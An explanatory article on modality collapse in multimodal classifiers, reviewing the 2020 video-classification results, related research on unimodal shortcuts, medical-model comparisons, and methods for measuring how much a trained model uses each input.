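# Modality collapse in multimodal learning: why single-input models can beat multi-input ones

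## What does it mean for a multimodal classifier to discard an input?

Multimodal learning is machine learning with models that take more than one kind of input, such as video frames, sound and text. Researchers call each kind a modality. When a program is recognising what people are doing in a video clip, the soundtrack ought to help, since a lawnmower is easy to hear even when it is out of shot. Yet Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) reported in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that video classifiers with several modalities often scored lower than the best classifier with only one. Other researchers then found that such networks can end up hardly using one of their inputs. Researchers now most often call this modality collapse, though it has had several other names.

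A multimodal classifier might use video and sound to sort short clips into three actions: drumming, mowing and swimming. The usual design gives each modality its own encoder, a neural network that turns the input into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Wang and colleagues gave their video encoder blocks of 16 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, and gave their audio encoder the sound as a grid of 100 time steps by 40 frequency bands. The step that combines the modalities is called fusion. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, classify networks by the layer at which fusion happens. In early fusion, the inputs join at the first layer. In late fusion, each modality has its own encoder until the end of the network. In intermediate fusion, they join somewhere in between. A unimodal model has only one modality, so it needs no fusion.

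After late fusion, a classifier computes one number for each action, the class score. In the simplest case, which Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, write out in full, the scores are a plain sum:

scores = V·v + A·a + b

Here v and a are the feature vectors for video and audio, V and A are the blocks of classifier weights that multiply them, and b is a constant for each class. Suppose a clip shows drumming, and the video contributes scores of 2 for drumming, 1 for mowing and 0 for swimming, while the audio contributes 1, −1 and 0. If b is zero, the totals are 3, 0 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Drumming gets 0.91 and the other two get about 0.045 each. The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of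 error, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, so here it is 0.095. With the video alone, drumming would have a probability of 0.67 and the loss would be 0.41.

Training uses gradient descent to lower the average loss over a set of example clips. The computer calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Naive joint training updates both encoders and the classifier at once, using a single loss on the fused output.

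Engineers hold back some clips from training. Training accuracy is the network's accuracy on the clips it trained on, and validation accuracy is its accuracy on the held-back clips, which is a better guide to how it will do on new ones. A network might get 99% of its training clips right and 70% of the held-back ones. Much of that gap comes from overfitting, which means learning patterns that hold only in the training clips, such as the hum of a camera that happened to film most of the drummers.

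### Why the joint model should never lose

Wang and colleagues start from a simple argument that a second input cannot hurt. Suppose we copy the encoder, weights V and constants b of a trained video-only classifier into the joint network and set every entry of A to zero. The term A·a then vanishes whatever the audio encoder produces, so the joint network gives every clip the same scores as the video-only model. The drumming clip still gets 2, 1 and 0, and accuracy is the same on any set of clips. An audio-only model can be copied in the same way, with V set to zero. The joint network can therefore reproduce every unimodal solution, so its best setting is at least as good as the best unimodal one.

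The argument so far is only about which weight settings exist. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the training loss, and nothing in that procedure steers it towards the copy. Wang and colleagues write that, in practice, "this solution is not found".

Another problem is that gradient descent lowers the *training* loss, and the copy seldom has the lowest training loss. The soundtrack can nearly always help a network fit its training clips a little more closely, if only through the camera hum. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore end at a setting that fits the training clips better than the copy does but new clips worse, so a joint model can lose to a unimodal one without having failed to minimise its loss. Wang and colleagues saw something like this in a joint network that had higher training accuracy but lower validation accuracy than the unimodal one.

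The argument also applies only to tasks that one modality can do alone. Wang and colleagues exclude tasks such as matching a soundtrack to its pictures, which have no unimodal model to compare against. Visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image, is an awkward case. In *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) see no point in checking unimodal accuracy there, because the same image has different answers for different questions.

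### Three claims that get merged

People who write that a network ignores, wastes or underuses an input may mean any of the following.

- (a) The joint model is less accurate than the best unimodal model. Wang and colleagues call the shortfall the performance drop.
- (b) An encoder inside the joint model is worse than the same encoder after training alone. The standard check is a linear probe: freeze the encoder, fit a simple classifier to its features, and see how accurate that classifier is.
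- (c) The joint model's output barely changes when someone removes an input, for instance by replacing the soundtrack with silence.

Each can be true without the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a video-only model gets 70% of validation clips right and an audio-only model gets 40%, and consider three joint networks.

| | Accuracy with both inputs | Probe of video encoder | Probe of audio encoder | Predictions that change without sound | What holds |
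|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 68% | 70% | 40% | 25% | (a) only |
| Network 2 | 75% | 62% | 35% | 30% | (b) only |
| Network 3 | 70% | 70% | 40% | 0% | (c) only |

Removing the pictures changes most predictions in all three networks. Network 1 has two good encoders, but its classifier gives the audio too much weight and so gets clips wrong that it would have got right from the pictures alone. In Network 2, both encoders are weaker than they would have been after training alone, but they make different mistakes, and together they beat the video-only model by five points. Network 3 is the zero-weights copy, which an engineer assembled from two encoders trained separately. Its audio encoder is as good as it was before assembly, but the classifier discards that encoder's output.

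Network 2 has a close counterpart in real data. Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers*, trained a late-fusion network on VGGSound, a dataset of clips in 309 sound classes. The joint network reached 49.5% on test clips, against 46% for audio alone. But a probe of its video encoder scored 15.9%, compared with 23.8% for a video encoder trained alone. On the training clips, the joint network scored 99.9% and a video-only model 99%, while a probe of the joint network's video encoder scored only 35%. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern on VGGSound, with both encoders worse than their unimodal counterparts and the video encoder worse by more. A joint network can therefore beat the unimodal models without having learned what it could from each input.

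How much (b) matters is open to dispute, because a probe detects only features that are useful on their own. Du, Teng and colleagues distinguish these from paired features, which a network can learn only by seeing the modalities together. On certain VGGSound classes, their joint network's accuracy exceeded the sum of the two unimodal models' accuracies. So an encoder can score lower in a probe than its unimodal counterpart and still contribute something the counterpart lacks.

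(c) is not always a fault, either. If the soundtrack contains nothing about the action that the pictures lack, a network loses nothing by ignoring it. (c) also concerns the output, which can change without accuracy falling. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, an audit of models that answer questions about videos of traffic accidents, found that removing the video consistently improved accuracy on one benchmark, MM-AU. The answers must have changed, so the models were using the video, even though it made them less accurate.

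### Where the names come from

The research literature has at least half a dozen names for all this, and different tasks gave rise to them.

The term *unimodal bias* comes from visual question answering. In *RUBi* (2019), Cadene, Dancette and colleagues criticized models for often exploiting "unimodal biases" to answer without using the image. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a model can learn to answer "yellow" from the words "what", "color" and "bananas". A model that receives only the question gets about 44% of answers right on a standard dataset, VQA v2. Their criticism is claim (c), although much of the evidence was indirect. Accuracy fell sharply on a test set with different answer frequencies from the training set, which suggests that the models made little use of the image but doesn't measure how little. *MM-SHAP* (2022), a paper on measuring each modality's contribution,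 uses *unimodal collapse* for the case where a multimodal system in effect reduces to a unimodal one, which is also (c). Zhang and colleagues use the older term, unimodal bias, to mean instead that a network learns from its modalities at different times during training. A network with that kind of bias may still learn both inputs in the end.

Greedy learning is also about (c). Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, call a training process greedy when it produces models that rely on only one modality. They hypothesise that this is the modality that is fastest to learn from. One of their networks recognised hand gestures from a colour camera and a depth camera. Cutting the colour branch off from the depth information lowered that branch's accuracy by 63%, while cutting the depth branch off from the colour information lowered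 its accuracy by 1%.

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved for a simplified kind of data that the encoders of a late-fusion network learn only a subset of the modalities. They attribute the network's drop in performance to the modalities its encoders fail to learn. They also trained a network to classify items from an image and a text, and found classes, such as "fabric", where the image-only model had some success but the joint network's image encoder scored zero.

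Du, Teng and colleagues define modality laziness only by the linear probe, so it is the purest case of (b). (Du's 2021 paper called much the same thing modality failure.) They trained joint networks in five ways on two video datasets, and in every case both encoders did worse in the probe than encoders trained alone. The weaker modality, meaning the one whose unimodal model is less accurate, lost the most. One example is the encoder for optical flow, which maps how each point in the picture moves from frame to frame. On UCF101, a set of clips of human actions, this encoder scored 48% after joint training with simple linear fusion, compared with 75% after training alone.

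Underutilisation is the loosest of the terms. *Detecting Incidental Correlation in Multimodal Learning via Latent Variable Modeling* (Makino et al., 2023) applies it to networks that generalise worse than their unimodal counterparts or make predictions that depend on only some of the modalities, so either (a) or (c) is enough for the term to apply.

The term "modality collapse" comes from work on generative models. *Mitigating Modality Collapse in Multimodal VAEs via Impartial Optimization* (Javaloy, Meghdadi and Valera, 2022) used it for variational autoencoders, which learn to generate data like their training examples. Given pictures with captions, such a model may fit the pictures well and neglect the captions. The autoencoder is supposed to reproduce the neglected modality, whereas a classifier is supposed to use it to predict a label. Because the autoencoder has no class labels to predict,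 none of the three claims quite applies to it.

The term then became less exact as it moved to classifiers. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) defines collapse as relying on a subset of the modalities, which is (c). The paper cites the 2020 results of Wang and colleagues as an early report of collapse, but those results show (a). One of the paper's own experiments evaluates the encoder of the modality that drops out, which bears on (b).

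*Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that combine images and text, defines collapse as a unimodal model being about as accurate as the multimodal one. This is a weaker condition than (a), since a tie is enough. The survey also warns that comparing accuracies does not show how much a model uses each modality. That objection seems right, and it counts against the survey's own definition.

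Later papers still use these terms inconsistently. *Does Text Actually Help?* (2026), on forecasting from numbers and written reports together, treats modality imbalance, greedy learning and under-utilisation as names for the same failure. *MiMIC* (2026), on searching collections of images and text, uses "collapse" to mean overfitting to a dominant modality while the others "lose representational capacity", a mixture of (b) and (c). *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026), on language models that also take other kinds of input, uses it to mean (c) without (b). The encoder passes the information on, but the decoder, which produces the answer, does not use it.

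## What did the 2020 experiments find?

The best-known evidence for claim (a), that a joint model can be less accurate than the best unimodal model, comes from a paper that Wang and colleagues at Facebook AI presented at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition in June 2020. They trained video classifiers on colour (RGB) frames, optical flow and audio, using each modality alone and every combination, and compared how well the models classified videos held back from training.

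Most of the experiments used three datasets of similar size. Kinetics has 260,000 videos of 400 human actions, and Wang and colleagues trained on 240,000 of them and tested on 20,000. They drew Mini-Sports from Sports-1M, a collection of 1.1 million videos of 487 sports, and again used 240,000 videos for training and 20,000 for testing. Mini-AudioSet comes from AudioSet, which has two million videos labeled with 527 kinds of sound. Because some sounds are far more common than others, they removed the rarest classes and some of the videos from the common ones, which left 243,000 videos and 418 classes. A video in AudioSet can have several labels, such as speech and a barking dog.

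For each encoder, Wang and colleagues used a 50-layer residual network, a standard design for image recognition. The version for frames and flow had filters that also span time. The model used late fusion. It joined the feature vectors end to end (concatenation), passed the result through two fully connected layers, and computed the class scores from the output. Unlike the plain sum in the previous section, these layers can respond to particular combinations of sound and picture. The zero-weights argument still holds, because the first layer can give zero weight to the features from one encoder. Wang and colleagues also tried zero, one and four fully connected layers, and two worked best.

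The researchers trained the encoders and fusion layers together from scratch on a single loss. To test a model, they took ten evenly spaced short clips from each video, cropped each to the centre of the frame, and averaged the predictions. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of videos whose highest-scoring class is the right one.

### The scores

For AudioSet, the metric is mean average precision (mAP). For each sound, the model's scores rank all the test videos. The average precision is 100 if every video that contains the sound ranks above every video that doesn't, and it falls as the two groups mix more. The mAP is the mean of these values over all the sounds.

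| Dataset and score | Joint model | Joint score | Best unimodal model | Unimodal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, top-1 | RGB + audio | 71.4 | RGB | 72.6 | −1.2 |
| Kinetics, top-1 | RGB + flow | 71.3 | RGB | 72.6 | −1.3 |
| Kinetics, top-1 | flow + audio | 58.3 | flow | 62.1 | −3.8 |
| Kinetics, top-1 | RGB + flow + audio | 70.0 | RGB | 72.6 | −2.6 |
| Mini-Sports, top-1 | RGB + audio | 60.2 | RGB | 62.7 | −2.5 |
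| EPIC-Kitchens, nouns, top-1 | RGB + audio | 34.8 | RGB | 36.4 | −1.6 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, verbs, top-1 | RGB + audio | 57.4 | RGB | 56.6 | +0.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, actions, top-1 | RGB + audio | 23.7 | RGB | 24.9 | −1.2 |
| Mini-AudioSet, mAP | RGB + audio | 36.5 | audio | 29.1 | +7.4 |
| AudioSet, mAP | RGB + audio | 40.2 | audio | 32.4 | +7.8 |

On Kinetics, every combination of inputs was less accurate than its best single input. The network with all three inputs did worse than either the one with RGB and flow or the one with RGB and audio. Audio alone reached only 19.7% accuracy, and adding it to flow caused the largest drop.

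Adding audio reduced accuracy more with Adam and AdaGrad, two other common training algorithms that adjust the step size separately for each weight. With Adam, the RGB model scored 69.3% and the RGB and audio model scored 66.4%. With AdaGrad, they scored 68.9% and 65.2%. Plain gradient descent produced the most accurate models of the three, so Wang and colleagues used it in all their other experiments.

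EPIC-Kitchens is a dataset of cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view. It has 28,000 training videos, and a model must name the object (one of 352 nouns), what the person does with it (one of 125 verbs), and the action, which is the two together. Wang and colleagues used 152-layer encoders and pretrained the visual one on a large collection of other videos. They tested on kitchens that did not appear in the training videos. Adding sound to RGB video hurt accuracy on nouns and actions and helped slightly on verbs. That seems reasonable, since chopping and washing sound different, while chopping an onion sounds much like chopping a carrot. But if a model gets credit whenever the right verb is among its five best guesses, RGB alone does better on verbs too, with 84.1% against 83.3%.

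On AudioSet, by contrast, the joint network beat audio alone. It gained 7.4 points on mini-AudioSet, about twice the largest deficit in the table, and 7.8 points on the full AudioSet with 101-layer encoders (0.402 against 0.324, on the paper's scale from 0 to 1). These networks used the same late fusion and single loss function as the ones that lost on Kinetics.

Wang and colleagues do not say why AudioSet is different. One plausible reason is that its two modalities are closer in strength and carry different information. On mini-AudioSet, audio alone scored 29.1 and RGB alone 22.1, whereas on Kinetics RGB was more than three times as accurate as audio. Similar strength can't be enough by itself, though, because RGB and flow are both strong on Kinetics, at 72.6% and 62.1%, and combining them still did worse than using RGB alone. But flow is computed from the frames, so it may add little that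 the RGB encoder could not learn from them directly. With so few datasets, this is only a guess.

Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that the drop is consistent "on different tasks and benchmarks for video classification", which is too strong given the AudioSet result. Elsewhere in the abstract they write, more carefully, that the best unimodal network "often" outperforms the joint one.

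### Gains and losses on particular actions

Average accuracy over the 400 actions in Kinetics hides differences between classes. Wang and colleagues compared the joint RGB and audio network with the RGB network on each class, and found that sound helped on some and hurt on others. Snorkelling and feeding birds were among the classes where the joint network did worst relative to RGB alone, even though both have distinctive sounds and the audio-only model did reasonably well on them. On laughing, the joint network beat the RGB model but still lost to the audio-only model.

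They also calculated the accuracy of using, for each class, whichever of the audio, RGB and joint models was best at it. The result was 74.1%, 1.5 points above RGB alone. Nobody could build such a system, because it would need to know the right answer to decide which model to use. The figure is also inflated because they picked the best models on the same videos they used for testing. Still, it suggests that the soundtrack holds information about Kinetics actions that the RGB model lacks, so the joint network's lower average accuracy isn't simply a sign that sound is useless for the task.

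### Are differences of one or two points real?

Most of the losses are small, and the paper reports one of them inconsistently. Its tables give the naive RGB and audio network's top-1 score on Kinetics as 71.4 in two places and 71.7 in two others, so the drop is either 1.2 or 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

One way chance could affect the gap is through the choice of test videos. With 20,000 videos and accuracy near 72%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 0.45. Both networks were tested on the same videos, so the standard error of their difference should be smaller than that. The gap is 1.2 points, or 240 videos, which luck in the choice of videos is unlikely to explain.

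The other is random variation between training runs, because networks that start from different random weights end up with different scores. There is less evidence about this. Wang and colleagues repeated training three times for their remedy, Gradient-Blending, and reported a spread of 0.5 points or less in top-1 accuracy. They reported no repeats for the unimodal or naive joint models, explaining that variation is typically small on these datasets and that earlier papers also relied on single runs. If the naive networks vary as little as the remedy did, a loss of 1.2 points is probably real, and the losses of 2.5 points and more almost certainly are.

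The four Kinetics comparisons are also less independent than they seem, because three of them use the same RGB score. One lucky RGB run would make all three joint networks look worse. The mini-Sports result and the runs with Adam and AdaGrad don't have this problem, and the single-input model also did better in all of them.

The drop on Kinetics and mini-Sports therefore looks well established for these networks, though its exact size does not.

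The finding is also limited to tasks that one modality can do alone, and to networks whose encoders train jointly, mostly from scratch. Many successful video systems instead train separate networks on frames and flow, then combine them. Wang and colleagues set these systems aside as not comparable. Sound can still help on Kinetics, where Gradient-Blending reached 74.7% with RGB and audio, and adding dropout or fusing earlier put the naive network 0.2 or 0.3 points above RGB alone.

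### Earlier reports of strong single inputs

Wang and colleagues wrote that the drop "appears to be common" and cited four earlier papers. Those papers show single-input models doing surprisingly well, but mostly for a different reason, and the single-input model beats the multi-input one in only some of them.

One of the four, *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016), is about visual question answering. It pointed out that many questions in the standard dataset could be answered correctly without looking at the picture. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. On the whole dataset, a model that received only the question scored 48.2. Three models that also received the image scored 54.4, 57.1 and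 60.4, so adding the image helped each time.

Goyal and colleagues worried that the models with images were also exploiting the lopsided answers. For most questions they collected a second, similar image with a different answer, so that the question alone could not determine the answer. When they tested the three models on the balanced data without retraining, scores fell by six to seven points. This is evidence for something like claim (c), underuse of the image, but not for (a). Wang and colleagues list visual question answering among the cross-modal tasks that they distinguish from their own, so it is an odd precedent.

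In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) studied a task with two text inputs, a premise and a hypothesis. A model decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. When they hid the premise, their model was still right 69.0% of the time on SNLI, a large dataset for this task, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Paid workers had written the hypotheses to fit assigned labels, and some of the words they chose gave the label away. The best model with both sentences scored 89.3%, and models with both sentences did better on most of the ten datasets in the study. The clear exception was the SPR dataset, where the hypothesis alone gave 86.6% and the best published result with both sentences was 80.6%. That looks like (a), but the two figures come from different models, so the missing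 premise is not the only thing that changed.

The evidence from dialogue is closer to the 2020 finding. Alamri, Cartillier and colleagues (2019), in *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog*, built a dataset of conversations about home videos. A model ranks 100 candidate replies to the latest question and is scored on how near the top it places the right one (the mean of 1 divided by its rank, times 100). Their network scored 53.4 with the question, the earlier conversation and the video. Adding the soundtrack lowered this to 53.0. Adding a single still frame to the question alone also lowered the score, from 36.1 to 35.1, although the video features helped.

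Alamri and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a model needs all the inputs to do best. The average rank of the right reply, where lower is better, supports them only slightly, at 4.39 with sound and 4.41 without. Their networks also used fixed features from pretrained video and audio encoders, so any failure occurred outside those encoders. Some of the language-only models' strength came from the data. *A Simple Baseline for Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (2019) gives the example of people asking how many people are in the video, when many of the videos show only one.

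The closest precedent is a study of simulated robots. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) took published models that move through virtual buildings and replaced one input with zeros, leaving the rest of the design unchanged. In one task, the agent follows written directions through a house that the simulator builds from photographs. In houses not used in training, the agent with directions but no vision reached its goal 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. In familiar houses, the full agent did better, reaching its goal 27.1% of the time compared with 23.0%. Thomason and colleagues suggested that in an unfamiliar house the images may be more noise than help.

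The result depended on the training method. In those runs the agent practised only along correct routes, regardless of the moves it would have chosen. When it followed its own choices during training, and so saw more of each house, the full agent reached the goal in unfamiliar houses 21.8% of the time, against 13.9% for the best agent that lacked an input. In another navigation task, an agent without language finished 4.11 metres from its target on average, and the full agent finished 4.17 metres away. When the task was to answer questions about a building once navigation was complete, the full models beat those missing an input by 64.0% to 48.8% on one dataset and by 88.3% to 43.5% on another.

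In much of this earlier work, a model does well with one input because the data let it skip the part of the task that was supposed to need the other. Better data can fix that, as Goyal and colleagues tried to do. Kinetics doesn't have this problem, because an RGB model that answers "juggling" from frames of someone juggling has done the task properly. The puzzle there is why a network that has the same frames and some extra information does worse.

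### How often do later comparisons find a drop?

Published medical studies rarely report the drop. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) examined 177 studies that compared unimodal prediction models with a multimodal one, which usually combined scans, patient records or laboratory data. The multimodal model beat the strongest unimodal model in an estimated 88.6% of them. Among the 169 studies that gave scores for both models, the multimodal model tied or lost in 15. An earlier review of 97 studies had found that the multimodal model won in 91%.

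Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median gain over the unimodal model was a modest 0.042. It was 0.127 where the unimodal model scored 0.70 or less, and only 0.023 where it scored above 0.90.

Feng's main concern is that many studies never find out how good the best single input is, because that requires training a separate model on each input. An estimated 46% of recent studies did this, down from 69% of older ones. Multimodal models' average gain over the best unimodal model trained was 0.046 in the studies that did and 0.080 in those that didn't. Feng then recalculated the gain for 78 of the studies that did, leaving out each one's strongest unimodal model, and the average rose from 0.046 to 0.108. A multimodal model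 can therefore seem to beat the best unimodal model when the study never trained that model.

The 88.6% figure is a poor guide to naive joint training for two more reasons. Feng's sample covers many kinds of clinical prediction models, and the figure does not separate out networks that train all their encoders together. Teams presumably have less reason to publish a multimodal model that loses to a simpler one. The test sets were also small, with a median of 150 patients in the recent studies, and fewer than half of the studies reported any measure of uncertainty for the gain.

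Narrower reviews in cancer research report similar results. *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, a systematic review of models that combine microscope images with molecular data, found 34 studies that compared multimodal with single-input models, and the multimodal model did better in all but one. The exception was MultiSurv, which ranked patients by survival better using clinical data alone (0.809 on a scale like AUROC's) than using its combination of molecular data and images (0.787).

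A meta-analysis on breast cancer, *Artificial intelligence for predicting pathological complete response to neoadjuvant therapy*, pooled eleven studies of unimodal models and nine of multimodal ones. The unimodal models averaged 0.77 and the multimodal models 0.80, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.337). The studies had different patients as well as different models, so this is much weaker evidence than a comparison on the same patients.

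The results change when one team tests all the methods under the same conditions. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) re-implemented 19 multimodal methods, including Gradient-Blending, and tested them on nine datasets. These ranged from 2,199 clips of people giving opinions to the UK Biobank health records of 488,131 people, with 23 kinds of data. They tuned each method's settings and used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They never put the same person's data in both the training and test sets. Of the papers whose methods they reproduced, 82% had reported unimodal baselines, but none had tuned settings systematically.

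They also built a simple late-fusion network for comparison. Across the nine datasets, they estimated a 53% probability that this network beats the best unimodal model by more than 1%, a 41% probability that the unimodal model wins by more than 1%, and a 6% probability that the two are about equal.

The unimodal model had the higher average on six of the nine datasets. On MOSI, a set of 2,199 opinion clips, the language-only model classified 40.8% correctly and the late-fusion network 32.3%. On MOSEI and CH-SIMS, two similar datasets, the language-only model led by 2.1 and 3.7 points. On the three hospital datasets, the unimodal model led by 0.001 to 0.014 in AUROC, well within the variation between folds. The late-fusion network won clearly on the UK Biobank (0.796 to 0.756) and on CREMA-D, a set of acted emotional speech, and narrowly on a successor to CH-SIMS.

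These experiments differ from those of 2020. Several of the encoders were already pretrained, including the language encoder, which may partly explain why language was so hard to beat. The fusion step was a transformer, which is more flexible than the two layers Wang and colleagues used. But the experiments show that it is ordinary for a multimodal model to lose to a model with one good input when both are built with equal care.

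The choice of encoder matters too. *What are you looking at?*, a study of how much medical models use each input, reports scores for several pairings of encoders on three tasks. With the best pairing for each task, the multimodal model beat the best single input on chest X-rays with clinical reports (0.966 to 0.941) and on eye images with patient data (0.907 to 0.899), but scans alone did better at predicting relapse in head and neck cancer (0.709 to 0.705). Compared with the better of its own two encoders working alone, the multimodal model scored higher in three of the eight pairings and lower in five. On the X-ray task, one language model scored 0.941 by itself, 0.966 with one image encoder and 0.927 with another.

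*UniMod* (2026), which introduces a method for medical diagnosis, includes two more cases. On a glaucoma dataset, a multimodal model adapted with LoRA, a low-compute way of fine-tuning a pretrained network, scored 0.716, below the models with one input, and had learned to call most patients positive. On CheXpert Plus, which pairs chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, text alone scored 0.961, while Gradient-Blending and another method for balancing modalities scored 0.919 and 0.918 with both inputs. The new method reached 0.966. The researchers had an interest in their method beating the others, but the text-only score is easy to believe, since a radiologist who writes a report has already looked at the X-ray.

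## How can one measure whether a trained model uses an input?

Comparing accuracies settles claim (a), but it reveals little about (b) or (c). For example, a classifier that sorts clips into drumming, mowing and swimming might get these invented scores on a test set where 40% of the clips show drumming.

| Model | Input at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Video-only | pictures | 78% |
| Audio-only | sound | 55% |
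| Joint | pictures and sound | 80% |
| Joint | pictures, with sound from another clip | 76% |
| Joint | sound, with pictures from another clip | 44% |

The joint model beats the video-only model by two points, so it has no performance drop. But the first three rows don't show where the two points came from. The joint model might use the soundtrack, or it might ignore it and have a slightly better video encoder because of a lucky random initialization. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, object to comparisons between models because small differences often come from random seeds or from how much tuning each model received. The tests below examine a single trained network instead.

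### Probing a frozen encoder

The linear probe tests claim (b). For the joint model's audio encoder, the probe's classifier is:

scores = P·a + c

Training adjusts only the weights P and the constants c, not the encoder that produces a. If the joint model's encoder scores lower than the audio-only model's, joint training has left it with less information about the label, or with information that a linear classifier cannot easily use.

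A probe can mislead in both directions. Network 3 in the earlier table passes even though it ignores the sound, and an encoder that has learned mostly paired features can fail. A probe usually gets some accuracy even from an encoder with random weights, so the useful figure is the difference in probe accuracy between the trained encoder and the random one.

### Removing or shuffling an input

The obvious test for claim (c) is to remove an input and see what changes. *MSNN-LINet* (2026) does this for a network with several input streams, setting one stream at a time to zero and defining that stream's contribution as the resulting loss of accuracy.

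One problem is that the network never saw a stream of zeros in training. Some of the loss may come from the strangeness of the input and not from the missing information. Shuffling partly avoids this, because each clip gets a real soundtrack that belongs to another test clip. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, based their measure on shuffling:

perceptual score = (accuracy − accuracy with the input shuffled) / Z

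Z is a scaling factor with two versions. Task normalisation divides the drop in accuracy by the largest possible gain in accuracy over always guessing the most common answer, and model normalisation divides it by the model's accuracy. In the example, shuffling the sound lowers accuracy by 4 points, which gives 4/60 = 6.7% with task normalisation and 4/80 = 5% with model normalisation. Shuffling the pictures lowers it by 36 points, which gives 60% and 45%.

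Gat and colleagues tested the score on artificial data where the label depended on the product of two inputs. A linear model cannot compute a product, and its scores for the two inputs averaged about 0.4 and 0.6 points before scaling. A small neural network's scores were about 36 and 37 on the same kind of data. The score therefore measures how much a particular model uses an input, and a low score doesn't mean the input is uninformative.

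The test also exposed a flaw in SocialIQ, a dataset in which a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a video is right. One model scored 67.4%. Shuffling the videos lowered this to 64.4%, while shuffling the answers lowered it to 57.1%, the same as always guessing the more common label. A model given only the answers scored 68.7%. Correct answers tended to sound positive, and an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier scored 66.7% without being trained on the dataset.

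On visual question answering, Gat and colleagues claim that newer, more accurate models consistently tend to use the image less. Their results support this only in part. On VQA v2, the most accurate of four models lost the most accuracy when the images were shuffled (32.5 points, against 26.4 to 30.6 for the others). The claim fits better on VQA-CP, a version of the dataset in which the training and test answers have different frequencies. There the most accurate model, CSS, got 83.1% of yes/no questions right with the correct images and 82.5% with shuffled ones. CSS adds altered training examples, which changes how often "yes" is the right answer. When Gat and colleagues trained an older model with the new answers but left the images and questions unaltered, it scored 57.5% overall, almost the same as CSS's 57.9%.

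Redundant inputs are the main source of error in these tests. Suppose a second network receives pictures and sound that carry the same information, and relies on both equally. It scores 80% with both inputs, 79% with either one blanked, and 40% with both blanked. Blanking one input at a time gives each a contribution of one point, as if the network used neither. For this reason, *MSNN-LINet* treats low contributions from every stream, together with high accuracy, as a sign of redundancy.

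A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles this case better. It averages an input's contribution over every order of adding the inputs. Sound adds 39 points if it comes first and 1 point if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20 points. The pictures have the same value.

Shuffling would give yet another result for this network. Accuracy would probably fall a long way, because each clip would have the pictures of one action and the sound of another, and the network would have no good way to choose between them. *SHAPE* (2022), which proposes a measure based on Shapley values, criticises the perceptual score because shuffling creates a new data distribution, so the score partly measures how strongly the inputs are correlated. Replacements from clips of the same class and from clips of other classes can also push accuracy in opposite directions, and the two effects can cancel.

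The four points that our first network lost could also be a net figure, if shuffling the sound introduced ten errors per hundred clips and corrected six. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) attributes inconsistent findings across studies to the reliance on accuracy. Counting how many predictions change is a more direct test of (c) and needs no extra model runs.

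### Cutting one branch off from the other

Wu and colleagues devised the conditional utilisation rate for networks with intermediate fusion. In their networks each modality has its own branch, fusion modules pass information between the branches at several layers, and each branch makes a prediction. The network's answer is the average of the two. To isolate a branch, they replaced the information arriving from the other branch with its average over the training set. The rate is the share of accuracy that the branch then loses:

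u(sound | pictures) = (A − A′) / A

The utilization rate for sound is (A − A′)/A, where A is the picture branch's accuracy when it receives information about the sound and A′ is its accuracy without that information. The rate for pictures is calculated the same way from the sound branch. Suppose the joint model in our example has two branches that exchange information like this. If its picture branch falls from 80% to 76% without the sound, the rate for sound is 0.05. If its sound branch falls from 78% to 39% without the pictures, the rate for pictures is 0.5. The difference between the rates, 0.45, measures how unevenly the network uses its two inputs.

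They trained many networks on three datasets, varying the learning rate and the random start. The average difference between the rates was about 0.4 on NVGesture, the gesture clips described earlier, and about 0.1 on ModelNet40, where the two inputs are front and back views of an object. It was about 0.3 on a set of handwritten digits that pairs a grey image with a coloured one, where the colour almost determines the digit in the training data but hardly helps identify it in the validation data.

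Lopsided networks sometimes beat unimodal ones. The joint network scored 90.1% on ModelNet40, against 89.3% for the best single view, and 79.8% on gestures, against 77.6%. In these cases claim (c), or something close to it, held but claim (a) did not. On the digits, the joint network relied on colour and scored 45.3% once the colours changed, against 99.1% for the grey-only network.

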